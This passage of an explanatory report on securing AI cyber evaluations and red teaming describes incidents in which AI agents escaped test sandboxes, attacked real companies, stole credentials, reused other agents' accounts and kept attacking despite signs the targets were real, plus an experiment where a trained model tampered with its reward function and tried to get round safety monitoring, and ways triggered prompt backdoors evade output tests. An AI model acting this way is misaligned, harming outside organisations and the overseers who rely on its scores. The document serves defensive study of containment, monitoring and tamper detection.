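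The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation, so the agents had up to three days on the open internet.

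OpenAI (2026) explains that the prompt named the simulated networks agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but didn't say what they could do online. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. The runs also weren't fully separate. One agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. GPT-5.6 Sol also used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

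Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled classifiers. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Approval for internet access should therefore expire whenever a more capable model enters the test, just as a tester's credential expires on a set date.

### The misconfigured environment at Irregular

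Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the prompts told Claude it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the environment was online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup.

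Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. It began its review and stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

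| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
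| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that it was real |

Other developers' models ran in the same environment. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target, and had operated the site with credentials it found. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model also compromised an outside organisation during Irregular's tests.

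Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the match between the fictional and real domain names to "human oversight" in a background check. It also says that the real domain was not widely known and that new domains can overlap with fictional ones after an evaluation is built. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objects that these are different explanations and that Irregular doesn't say which applies. The difference matters because Irregular plans to recheck names before every run, which Woodward thinks would directly address only domains that became relevant later. If the test had had no route to the internet, the name would have been harmless whatever the reason for the match.

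Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. In September it withdrew the strongest form of that claim. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Testers therefore can't rely on a model to stop if a sandbox is open.

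### Matching the control to the cause

The three cases look alike from the outside, but a control that would have prevented one might have done nothing for another.

| Case | Cause | Control that fits | Control that would have done little |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Flaws in a shared internal service | A separate package store for each run, with no route to the internet, and a second network barrier | Checking that the sandbox had no direct internet connection, because it had none |
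| AISI | Internet permission without clear limits | A short list of permitted destinations, enforced by the network and stated in the prompt | Stronger walls between the sandbox and AISI's systems, because no agent tried to break through them |
| Irregular | A setup error | An attempt to connect to the internet before each run, which must fail before the run can start | A search for unknown software flaws, because the path was already open |

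A list of permitted destinations works only if it is narrow. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) attributes a similar incident at Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, to an overly permissive list. A site that lets users post files, run programs or relay messages can give a model access to much of the internet, so testers should judge each destination by everything a model could do there.

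Real-time monitoring applies to all three causes because it doesn't depend on knowing in advance how a model will escape. It is also the control most likely to fail because of poor human judgement, as it did on 27 June.

### Anthropic's practices for partners

On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a new set of practices. It had paused outside cyber evaluations of those models after the incidents and resumed them under these practices, which it also follows internally.

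#### Isolation

By default, evaluations run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API, which the testing software uses to send prompts and receive replies. The partner has to verify this before every evaluation. The rule would have prevented all four incidents at Irregular. If applied strictly, it would also have excluded OpenAI's package service, so testers would have to copy the necessary software into the sandbox before the run. This is less convenient, because testers who forget a package may have to start again, but it removes the need to connect to a shared server.

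#### Keys outside the sandbox

API keys should stay outside the test environment. A small relay program on another machine can receive each request, add the key and pass the request on to the API. The attacker who stole METR's key in March got it by asking an agent, and a relay prevents this because the agent can't read the key. Someone who controls the agent could still send requests through the relay, so the relay needs a spending limit and should accept connections only while a test is running.

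The same principle applies to every other credential in the sandbox. Any password a task requires should be a fake that works only on the imitation network. If a service needs a real credential, each run should have its own.

#### Checks before the run

Partners should have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining the sandbox's configuration and then by trying to escape. Anthropic wants close human supervision, no internet connection and ideally a second sandbox around the first. The model has instructions to stop and report if it gets out.

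A check like this might have exposed the flaws in OpenAI's package service, since the models later found them without being asked to. It would have to cover every service the sandbox can reach, and it should use the most capable model in the test, because a weaker one may miss some flaws. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, so a long escape test before each job is unrealistic. A tester can instead run the full check whenever the environment or the model changes, and have a script try a few outside connections before every run. The script would add a few seconds to each of Leila's 2,000 runs.

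#### Solvable tasks

Partners should confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it. In OpenAI's data, the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 tasks but made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they worked.

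The easiest way to check a task is to run a known solution against the live environment, which also shows whether the target is switched on. No known solution exists when a test is meant to find out whether a model can do something nobody has done before. For such tasks, testers can limit the working time and give the agent a reliable way to report that it is stuck and end the run. The early Opus 4.6 incident began after the model could not abort its task. A time limit may make a persistent model look less capable than it is, so testers should report the limit with the score.

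Giving agents solvable tasks reduces the pressure to take unsanctioned actions but does not remove it. In some of AISI's runs, agents took such actions even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

#### Scope as instructions

Every prompt should list the permitted targets, actions and networks, and should phrase limits as instructions. Anthropic's example is "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox is misconfigured, the instruction still clearly applies, but the statement about access is false and gives the model a reason to treat real websites as part of the simulation.

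Irregular gave models the internal addresses of the fictional target, but this didn't forbid them from looking elsewhere, and Anthropic found that none of the four prompts stated which systems were in scope. In Anthropic's reruns, clues that the attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 go ahead with it much less often. Better instructions would probably have helped with that model, though the Mythos 5 results suggest that they can't be the only barrier.

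In OpenAI's experiments with ExploitGym, the instructions and software that accompany its released coding product reduced a model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than 100-fold in some tests. A tester who needs the cyber classifiers off may not need to remove the instructions about staying within bounds. The rule of least access can apply to safeguards, with the tester switching off only those that would interfere with the measurement.

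#### Real-time monitoring

Evaluators should continuously track the model's thinking, actions and network activity with a monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise. If a run goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Anthropic's monitor blocks the out-of-scope action before it takes effect.

According to Irregular, ordinary security tools struggle here because most of what a model does in a hacking test is an attack and looks like one. The incidents were also rare, occurring in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, someone who read 100 randomly chosen transcripts would have at most a 1% chance of seeing one. But over thousands of runs, the chance that at least one incident occurs is much higher.

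A monitor given the test's scope only has to check whether an action is aimed at a permitted target, not whether it is malicious, and a simple rule about network addresses is often enough. In Anthropic's tests, new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the Mythos 5 incident, but a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed it, because that monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. The network check should therefore work without reading the model's reasoning.

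### When to stop a run

OpenAI has expanded its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions across training and evaluations. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But an extra warning might have changed little, because staff had let the evaluation continue after the warning of 27 June.

OpenAI's new rule on pausing addresses that problem more directly. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The 27 June alert was real, so under this rule, tracing it to an evaluation would not have been enough to keep the run going.

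On 19 July, the rule could have saved more than four hours. An alert went off at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. If staff had received the alert within half an hour and paused the evaluation within another half hour, the agents would have stopped by 13:03.

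The rule still depends on people who may be asleep or reluctant to interrupt a colleague's experiment. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and on tools to halt every run of a given type at once. For tests with classifiers off, it would be safer if the software stopped the run as soon as an alarm went off and a person decided whether it could restart. False alarms would waste some overnight hours, but that is much less serious than an attack on a stranger's server.

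A separate rule should require someone outside the testing team to confirm, before tests restart, how the agents got out, what else they could reach by the same route and whether any accounts or messages they created still exist. OpenAI closed the path it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, three days after the outage began. On 19 July, agents from a different model regained administrator rights over the package service by using material that earlier agents had left in its storage.

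OpenAI has also made changes that don't depend on anyone responding to an alert. It removed the package service from the research environment where the incident happened and required high-risk code to run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network restrictions. These workloads are not allowed direct or indirect internet access, although some can use a store of saved web pages. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before staff could use it internally. A check before public release would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it.

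### From company rules to a shared standard

Anthropic's practices cover partners that test its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI announced in August that it would review how it agrees on the scope of tests with outside testers, handles requests for internet access and reduced safeguards, and sets expectations for credentials, monitoring and stop conditions. An evaluator that works for several developers may therefore have to follow several sets of rules, and could reasonably apply the strictest to all its tests.

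Irregular has promised an open white paper on best practices, including when models should have internet access during pre-release tests. OpenAI plans to take part. The Record noted that Irregular gave no publication date, and Woodward criticised the company's post for not saying who is responsible for the fixes or how to verify them. A useful white paper would specify checks that an outsider can repeat, such as confirming that particular connections fail before a run begins.

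AISI's own sandboxing guidelines recommend adapting the sandbox to the design of the evaluation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a topic for further research, but it contains no rules that a developer could write into a contract. Until a common standard exists, the contract for each test has to state the network limits, who can stop a run and how soon the evaluator must report a breach.

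### What a test loses without the internet

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate them. For instance, a model that could have looked up a recently published flaw may fail offline and seem safer than it is.

Internet access can also make a score too high. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face for the answers to their tasks, and a model that finds an answer online hasn't shown that it can work it out. The realism argument for an open connection therefore depends on whether the test measures what an attacker could achieve by any means or what the model can do by itself.

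Much of what agents need from the internet can also be provided without full access. AISI opened the connection mainly so that agents could download tools, and testers can load common tools and saved copies of reference pages in advance. If an agent needs something that wasn't loaded, testers can use its failed requests to decide what to add for the next run, though this would cause some delay.

For the few questions that require a live connection, Anthropic will work with evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. AISI now requires a justification for internet access instead of allowing it by default. A tester could run the whole evaluation offline and repeat a small part of it online under constant supervision. If Leila chose five of her forty tasks and ran each ten times online, at two hours a run, someone would have to supervise 100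 hours of activity. Comparing the online and offline results would give her an idea of how much internet access adds, while her other runs stayed offline.

### Extra access in AISI's December test

Access granted by mistake can distort a test's result as well as endanger outsiders. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute built without deliberately planting a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The model's cyber safeguards were off, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the model a head start by granting it extra access.

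The result shows that the model can compromise this network from that starting point, but an attacker without the extra access might need longer or fail. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The comparison between models is more robust if all of them had the same extra access, because then the access alone can't explain the newer models' success.

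Testers can catch this type of error with the same script that checks for outside connections. Before each of Leila's runs, the script would list every account, key and network path available to the model and compare them with the register. It would block the run if they differed. If her firm discovered only afterwards that the model had a privilege missing from the register, it should report exactly what access the model had and repeat some of the runs without that privilege.

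## Preventing changes to models, filters and test results

Tampering alters a model, its filters or its test results, and the alteration lasts until somebody finds and reverses it. A jailbreak, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged for the next user. Tampering usually requires write access, which Hurel and colleagues rate as the most dangerous type of access.

### What a tester could change

| Item | Example of tampering | Consequence |
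|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training the model to obey a secret phrase | Anyone who knows the phrase can switch off its refusals |
| System prompt (the standing instructions a deployed model receives) | Telling the model to ignore certain sources | Every user gets slanted answers |
| Classifiers | Raising the score at which a classifier blocks a request | Prohibited requests get through |
| Grading code | Counting partial harmful answers as refusals | The model looks safer than it is |
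| Answer key | Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one | A capable model appears to fail |
| Reported results | Leaving out successful jailbreaks | The developer releases a model without fixing them |

A tester can do the same damage by mistake, for example by making a classifier less sensitive for an afternoon's experiment and forgetting to restore it. Real users then have weaker protection.

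A dishonest tester without write access can still influence a classifier. Developers train new classifiers in response to reported jailbreaks, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, so mislabelled examples in a tester's report could teach a classifier to let some harmful requests through. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) suspect that developers vet data for the later stages of training less carefully than text from the public web. Someone other than the tester should therefore check the labels before the examples enter a training set.

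### The changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025 an xAI employee changed the system prompt of the company's chatbot, Grok, without asking anyone to confirm the change. The new text told Grok to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), users noticed the change because they could see xAI's prompts, and the company then reversed it. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said the employee had come from OpenAI, had meant to help and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

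At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. Grok's replies that week included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI said someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* noted that the company did not disclose who had done it.

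xAI reversed the change and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public code-hosting site, so that outsiders could comment on every edit, according to the statement VentureBeat quoted. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI was setting up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

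A red-team tester with permission to edit a live prompt could do the same thing, though neither change was a red-team case. In February one employee's judgement was enough to change the prompt. In May a review process existed, but somebody could change the live prompt without going through it. A server that rejects any prompt without a recorded approval would prevent that. Publishing prompts helps outsiders notice changes only if the published text matches what the model receives, and someone who can bypass review could edit the live prompt without updating the GitHub copy.

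In a later Grok incident, in August 2026, users exploited a loophole involving profile biographies to make Grok post offensive messages, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). Tighter employee permissions would not have stopped them. A developer facing strange output can quickly check for an insider's edit by comparing the live prompt with the approved one. If the two match, the developer can look at users' inputs and the other components.

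An older case at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, comes closer to tampering with a model, although it didn't involve red teaming either. ByteDance confirmed that it had fired an intern who "maliciously interfered" with model training, Fortune (2024) reported. It then sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), alleging that the intern had tampered with code in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. According to ByteDance, the interference affected a research project but no official ones (TechNode, 2024). If ByteDance's allegations are accurate, a daily comparison of the running code with the approved version might have exposed the tampering sooner.

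### Agents that would change their own scores

An AI agent working as a tester could also falsify results, especially if its training rewarded high scores however it got them. In August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment on how training can produce such an agent. A training environment sets tasks and scores the model's work, and the model learns to do whatever raises the score. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments where either a model had cheated during a real training run or reviewers had found that cheating was possible.

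The researchers then put the model through simulations, some of which drew on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. Another language model generated the result of every action, so no real systems were affected. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack infrastructure in the simulation. It would also tamper with its own reward function, the code that calculates its score, and it repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The researchers ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of Anthropic's public models, and none behaved as badly.

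The experiment shows that flawed training can make an agent willing to corrupt the measurement it is supposed to produce. Such flaws occur in real training. In a review that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the training environments in its production mix for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments. OpenAI reports that partly trained versions of several leading models reason about what their grader will reward, without special prompting.

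The experiment can't be used to estimate how often a production agent would falsify a red-team result, because Anthropic concentrated the flaws on purpose and its comparison with public models covered the cybersecurity simulations, not reward tampering. In an earlier Anthropic study, models that had learned milder forms of cheating went on to alter their reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. An agent that tampered at that rate would do so about three times in 2,000 runs. But the study used an artificial sequence of training tasks, so the rate may be quite different for the agent Leila leaves running overnight. Her firm doesn't need to know the rate if the agent can't change its score.

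### Why repeating the tests may miss tampering

Rerunning a developer's usual tests and looking for unusual answers can miss tampering. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested several openly available models, altering one component at a time, such as the model, its prompt or its tools. Automated graders then assessed the answers. Simple rules accepted 88.6% of answers from the altered systems, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, accepted 94.1%. A more capable grader therefore didn't solve the problem. The result is only weak evidence that better graders are worse at detecting tampering, because GPT-5-nano also accepted more answers from unaltered systems.

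In another experiment, Su and colleagues altered a prompt so that it caused harm only when a user's message contained a trigger. On ordinary test questions, the altered system made the same decisions as the original every time. On 58 questions with the trigger, 81% of its answers were harmful.

They also prove a limit on every test that looks only at outputs. Let *ε* be the average difference between the two systems' outputs on the test questions, where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. After *N* questions,

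(chance of flagging the altered system) − (chance of flagging the original) ≤ *N* × *ε*

If *ε* is 1 in 100,000, a test with 1,000 questions is at most one percentage point more likely to flag the altered system than the original. If *ε* is zero, adding questions doesn't make the test any better at telling the two apart.

Cryptographic fingerprints, the hashes that also protect logs, avoid this limit because they depend on the files, not the model's answers. The developer fingerprints each component of the approved system and records the results in a list called a manifest. Software later fingerprints the components in use and compares them with the manifest. In the study by Su and colleagues, this caught every change to a listed component, including the triggered prompt, but missed changes to anything unlisted. When the researchers altered the chat template, which arranges a conversation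 into the format the model reads, 86% of answers to triggered questions were harmful and every listed fingerprint still matched.

The manifest should cover the weights, system prompt, chat template, sampling settings, tools, and classifiers with their blocking thresholds. A matching fingerprint shows only that a file hasn't changed since approval, so an unsafe file that was approved will still match. Harmless edits also produce a mismatch, so someone has to review each mismatch.

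The developer can add a simple live check on classifiers by regularly sending them a few requests that they should block. This would reveal a classifier that somebody had switched off, but could miss one weakened on a single topic. Banerjee and Aarne propose a similar check for the filters that remove malicious training data.

### Keeping testing and release apart

Testers should work on copies. A tester's account can be allowed to read the approved model and write to a separate test store, but it should not be able to write to the store that supplies the released product. A release service with its own credential should move models into that store, and only from the developer's approved training output.

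Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorise each deployment, with an independent check that the deployed model matches the authorised version. The record should list who approved the model, the tests it went through and its intended behaviour. A second approval adds little if the second person just trusts the first, so each approver should compute the model's fingerprint separately. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls, so the release system should require two approvals whatever the requester's rank. An emergency return to an earlier version is a reasonable exception, because two people have already approved that version.

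These steps slow releases, and Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that the lost productivity discourages companies from adopting many such measures. A developer can limit the delay by keeping experimental changes in the test store, where one person can approve them, and requiring two approvals only for changes that reach users.

#### Grading and reruns

The grading code and answer key should sit on a machine that neither the tester nor the model under test can write to. The testing software sends a transcript to that machine and gets back a score. Testers need a way to dispute a wrong score, but someone else should make the correction and keep the original score on record.

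A second team can then check a sample of the results. If somebody has altered 5% of Leila's 2,000 scores, regrading 60 randomly chosen transcripts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered score. Regrading can't detect that the whole test ran on the wrong model, so the team should also repeat some tasks from the beginning. A single different outcome is weak evidence of a problem because the model's answers vary. If Leila reported 5 successes in 50 runs, chance could easily explain the second team getting 7, but somebody should investigate if it gets 20.

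A repeated test can give different results even if nobody has tampered with anything. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that developers often change prompts, filters or weights without changing a model's public name. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable and reversed it within four days, and the model was called GPT-4o throughout. A team that repeated an earlier test during those four days could have obtained different results.

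Ristea and Mavroudis also examined an identifier that OpenAI supplies to show which configuration produced a reply. They made 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. None of the names had an identifier stable enough to tie a result to one system, even when the name included a date. A new identifier leaves the second team unsure what it is testing, though it doesn't prove that the model's behaviour changed. The developer should give both teams the tested version's manifest and keep that version available until the rerun is finished.

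### Following one unsafe copy

Suppose the developer wants to know what a thief could do with stolen weights. With the classifiers off, it lets Leila fine-tune a copy of the release model until the copy no longer refuses harmful requests. The copy has almost the same size, format and name as the original, so people or software could confuse the two at several points.

| Point | What could go wrong | Check |
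|---|---|---|
| Making the copy | The fine-tuning job saves its changes over the original | Give the job read-only access to the original, then confirm that the original's fingerprint is the same as before |
| Storing the copy | A colleague mistakes a file called "candidate-final" for the release version | Register the copy's fingerprint as "test only" and have the release service reject it |
| Approving the release | An approver relies on the file name and signs for the copy | Both approvers compute the fingerprint and compare it with the one in the safety test report |
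| Preparing the model for the servers | Engineers compress the approved model, which changes its fingerprint, and someone substitutes a compressed version of the copy | A second person repeats the compression from the approved file and compares the results before both sign the new fingerprint |
| Loading the model | Someone swaps the files after approval | Each server fingerprints the weights it loads, refuses to start if they don't match, and repeats the check while running |
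| Directing users' requests | A wrong setting sends customers to the test server | The test server accepts only testers' credentials |
| Reporting results | Leila's jailbreak search runs on the copy, so the release model appears to have no refusals | The testing software records the manifest with every run |
| Training the next model | The copy's answers end up in the training data | Every transcript carries the fingerprint of the model that produced it, and the training software excludes the copy's |
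| Ending the test | A forgotten backup stays on a shared drive | The infrastructure manager searches every store for the copy's fingerprint, including compressed versions, and deletes what turns up |

Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about swaps, in which an attacker replaces legitimate weights with a compromised version. They recommend periodically checking the fingerprints of models in use, ideally through hardware that enforces the check. This works less well during training because the weights keep changing, leaving no fixed fingerprint to check against. Leila's fine-tuning job should therefore run on machines with no connection to the release model's training.

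Even harmless-looking answers from the copy could pass its traits to a model trained on them. Banerjee and Aarne describe research on this effect, called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits by training on its apparently unrelated text. The effect depends on both models sharing a base model, as Leila's copy and the developer's next model might. Removing only the visibly dangerous transcripts from the training data would therefore not be enough to prevent it.

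All the fingerprint checks depend on the manifest of approved components. If Leila, or an engineer helping her, could add the copy's fingerprint to that manifest, every server would accept the copy as the release version. The two approvers should each sign the manifest with their own hardware key, and the servers should reject a manifest that lacks either signature.

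## Monitoring the people who red-team

Separate approvals and signed manifests limit what a tester can change, but they don't show what she does with the access she is allowed. Leila's job is to send prohibited requests, get round classifiers and collect working exploits. Alarms designed to catch attackers would go off all day, and staff would soon ignore them. If she began working for a criminal, or someone stole her account and used it, the logs might look the same as those from her normal work.

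A more useful check compares what testers did with what they said they would do, so nobody has to decide whether a prompt is malicious.

### Checking the work against a declared plan

Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, including rules of engagement, which the evaluator and the company agree on beforehand, and audit trails, which record who connected to a server and what they did there. If the rules are precise enough, software can check the audit trail against them. Leila's plan for her second week, the jailbreak search, might look like this.

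| Item | Declared |
|---|---|
| Who | Leila, and one search agent with its own key |
| Model | Release candidate, safeguards on |
| Subject | Cybersecurity |
| Hours | Leila 09:00 to 18:00 on weekdays; agent 18:00 to 08:00 |
| Connection | The firm's server only |
| Volume | About 60,000 prompts a day, 300,000 in all |
| Findings | Reported on the day Leila finds them |

On Tuesday night the agent sends 150,000 prompts. The key, server, model and subject all match the plan, so the agent most likely found a promising approach and pursued it. Someone at the developer should phone the firm in the morning, ask why, and record a new daily figure. Suspending the agent would lose a night's work without protecting anyone, because the total budget still applies.

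On Wednesday afternoon, the developer's automated grader marks 31 of 40 answers to one wording of a prompt as fully compliant, but by evening Leila, the red-teamer, has not reported the result. She may still be confirming it, the grader may be wrong, or she may be withholding a jailbreak she could sell. The developer should ask both Leila and her manager for the finding that evening, even if it is rough, and have someone outside the test read the transcripts. If she sends the finding, the test continues. If the transcripts contain a working jailbreak and she says she has none, the developer should suspend her access and investigate with her firm.

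At 02:10 on Thursday, someone uses Leila's first-week credential to request the helpful-only model from an unfamiliar address. The system refuses because the credential has expired, but whoever made the request may hold her other credentials too. Software should revoke all of them at once, including the agent's key, and save the logs. A person should then phone Leila on a number already on file, because a thief may be reading her email. If the cause turns out to be an old script on her own laptop, the response will have interrupted her work for a morning.

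The developer shouldn't hold an ordinary deviation from a declared plan against a tester. Testers who expect to be penalized for every change will declare something as vague as "security testing, all hours", which makes comparing their plans with their activity useless.

The check is harder in the first week, when zero data retention hides the content of Leila's runs. Her firm can give the developer a fingerprint of the opening prompt for each of the forty tasks, with a random number in each prompt, as in the transcript log. Software then fingerprints the opening prompt of every new run as it arrives and raises an alert if the fingerprint isn't on the firm's list. This would catch a thief who tried a task outside the forty, but not a tester who added new instructions in a later step. It can't work for the jailbreak search, because those prompts change constantly.

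A dishonest tester who writes her own test plan can also misuse her access without departing from it. If a criminal wants an exploit for a particular program, the tester can include writing it as one of the tasks. A colleague at the firm who isn't working on the test should therefore read the tasks before the firm declares them, and ask why any real product is included.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

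Misuse by testers is probably rare, so even a good alarm will be wrong most of the time. Suppose developers have 500 testers in total, and one misuses his access in a given year. A general alarm has a 90% chance of catching him but wrongly flags 2% of testers every month. That makes about 120 false alarms a year, so the chance that any one alarm is real is below 1%. If comparing testers' activity with a declared plan cuts the false alarm rate to 0.2% a month, there are about 12 false alarms a year, and the chance rises to 7%.

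These figures are invented, and there is little public data on how often monitoring wrongly flags red teamers. But wherever misuse is rare, most alerts will be false. Even with the better alarm in this example, thirteen of every fourteen alerts are false, so reviewers should respond to most alerts by first asking the red teamer what happened, without accusing them. People who see frequent false alarms also learn to ignore true ones, as happened at METR before the theft of its key.

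### What research on insiders supports

Personnel security is the part of security that deals with trusted people. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines a human insider as someone who betrays trust by acting in potentially harmful ways. It concedes that many established practices in personnel security have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence", and calls the field immature and somewhat neglected compared with cyber security. Nobody can therefore rank the usual measures by how much harm each prevents, and the case for them rests mostly on what known insiders did.

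#### Screening

Most known insiders became active after they had joined, according to Martin and Mercer, and people who join with hostile intentions are less common. A check before hiring can't detect an intention that doesn't exist yet. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) list several Americans who misused government access, among them Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Both had authorised access to highly classified information, so official vetting had not kept either of them out. (Such lists say nothing about the people whom screening turned away, so they can't show that it is worthless.)

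Screening is better at finding facts than intentions. It can reveal a false employment history, a stake in a competitor or an undisclosed second job. The developer or firm should repeat it when someone gains much more dangerous access, such as access to a helpful-only model, and should limit it to matters relevant to the work. Questions about a tester's politics or past criticism of AI companies would discourage the independent-minded people a red team most needs.

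#### Separation of duties, second approvers and outside review

Martin and Mercer observe that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. Separation of duties makes that harder, and it can apply to the work itself as well as to access requests. The person who searches for jailbreaks shouldn't be the only one who grades them, and the person who runs the monitoring shouldn't be able to exempt herself from it. Pistillo and colleagues include the case of Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for San Francisco's city government. He was able to deny the city administrative control over parts of its own network because the controls let one person hold that much power.

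Requiring a second approver is worth the delay for a few actions that the first person couldn't undo, such as copying a working jailbreak out of encrypted storage, connecting a helpful-only model to the internet, or switching off a monitor. The second approver should come from another team and have time to ask questions.

Someone outside the team can also read a random sample of sessions and compare them with the plan. If a tester misuses 2% of her sessions, a reviewer who reads 20 of them a month has a 33% chance of seeing misuse in a given month and a 91% chance over six months, assuming he recognises it. Sampling is too slow to stop a theft, but it is useful because it can find patterns that no single alert would reveal and because testers know that somebody will read some of their sessions.

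#### Leavers

When a red-teamer gives notice, the firm should review her access, remove what her remaining work doesn't require and check what she has recently exported. If it waits until her last day, she could keep access she doesn't need for a month. The firm should also reassign her automated agents or shut them down. In an exit interview with someone outside her team, she may raise concerns she held back while her manager controlled her pay.

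#### Raising concerns

Colleagues may notice trouble before any software detects it, but that helps only if they can report it safely. A tester may be worried about a co-worker or about the company, and if her concern is about the company, her manager may be the wrong person to tell. She needs a channel for concerns that bypasses the team she is reporting.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026 illustrates the difficulty. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three allege OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports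 that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports their warning that safety staff will now be afraid to raise concerns.

The public statements don't settle who is right. A company can use a rule about sensitive information to protect secrets or as an excuse to remove a critic, and outsiders see the same announcement either way. If a company accuses a safety researcher of mishandling information, somebody who doesn't report to the managers she criticised should examine the evidence before the company dismisses her. This would delay a justified dismissal by some days, but the company could suspend her access in the meantime.

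### METR's practices in February 2026

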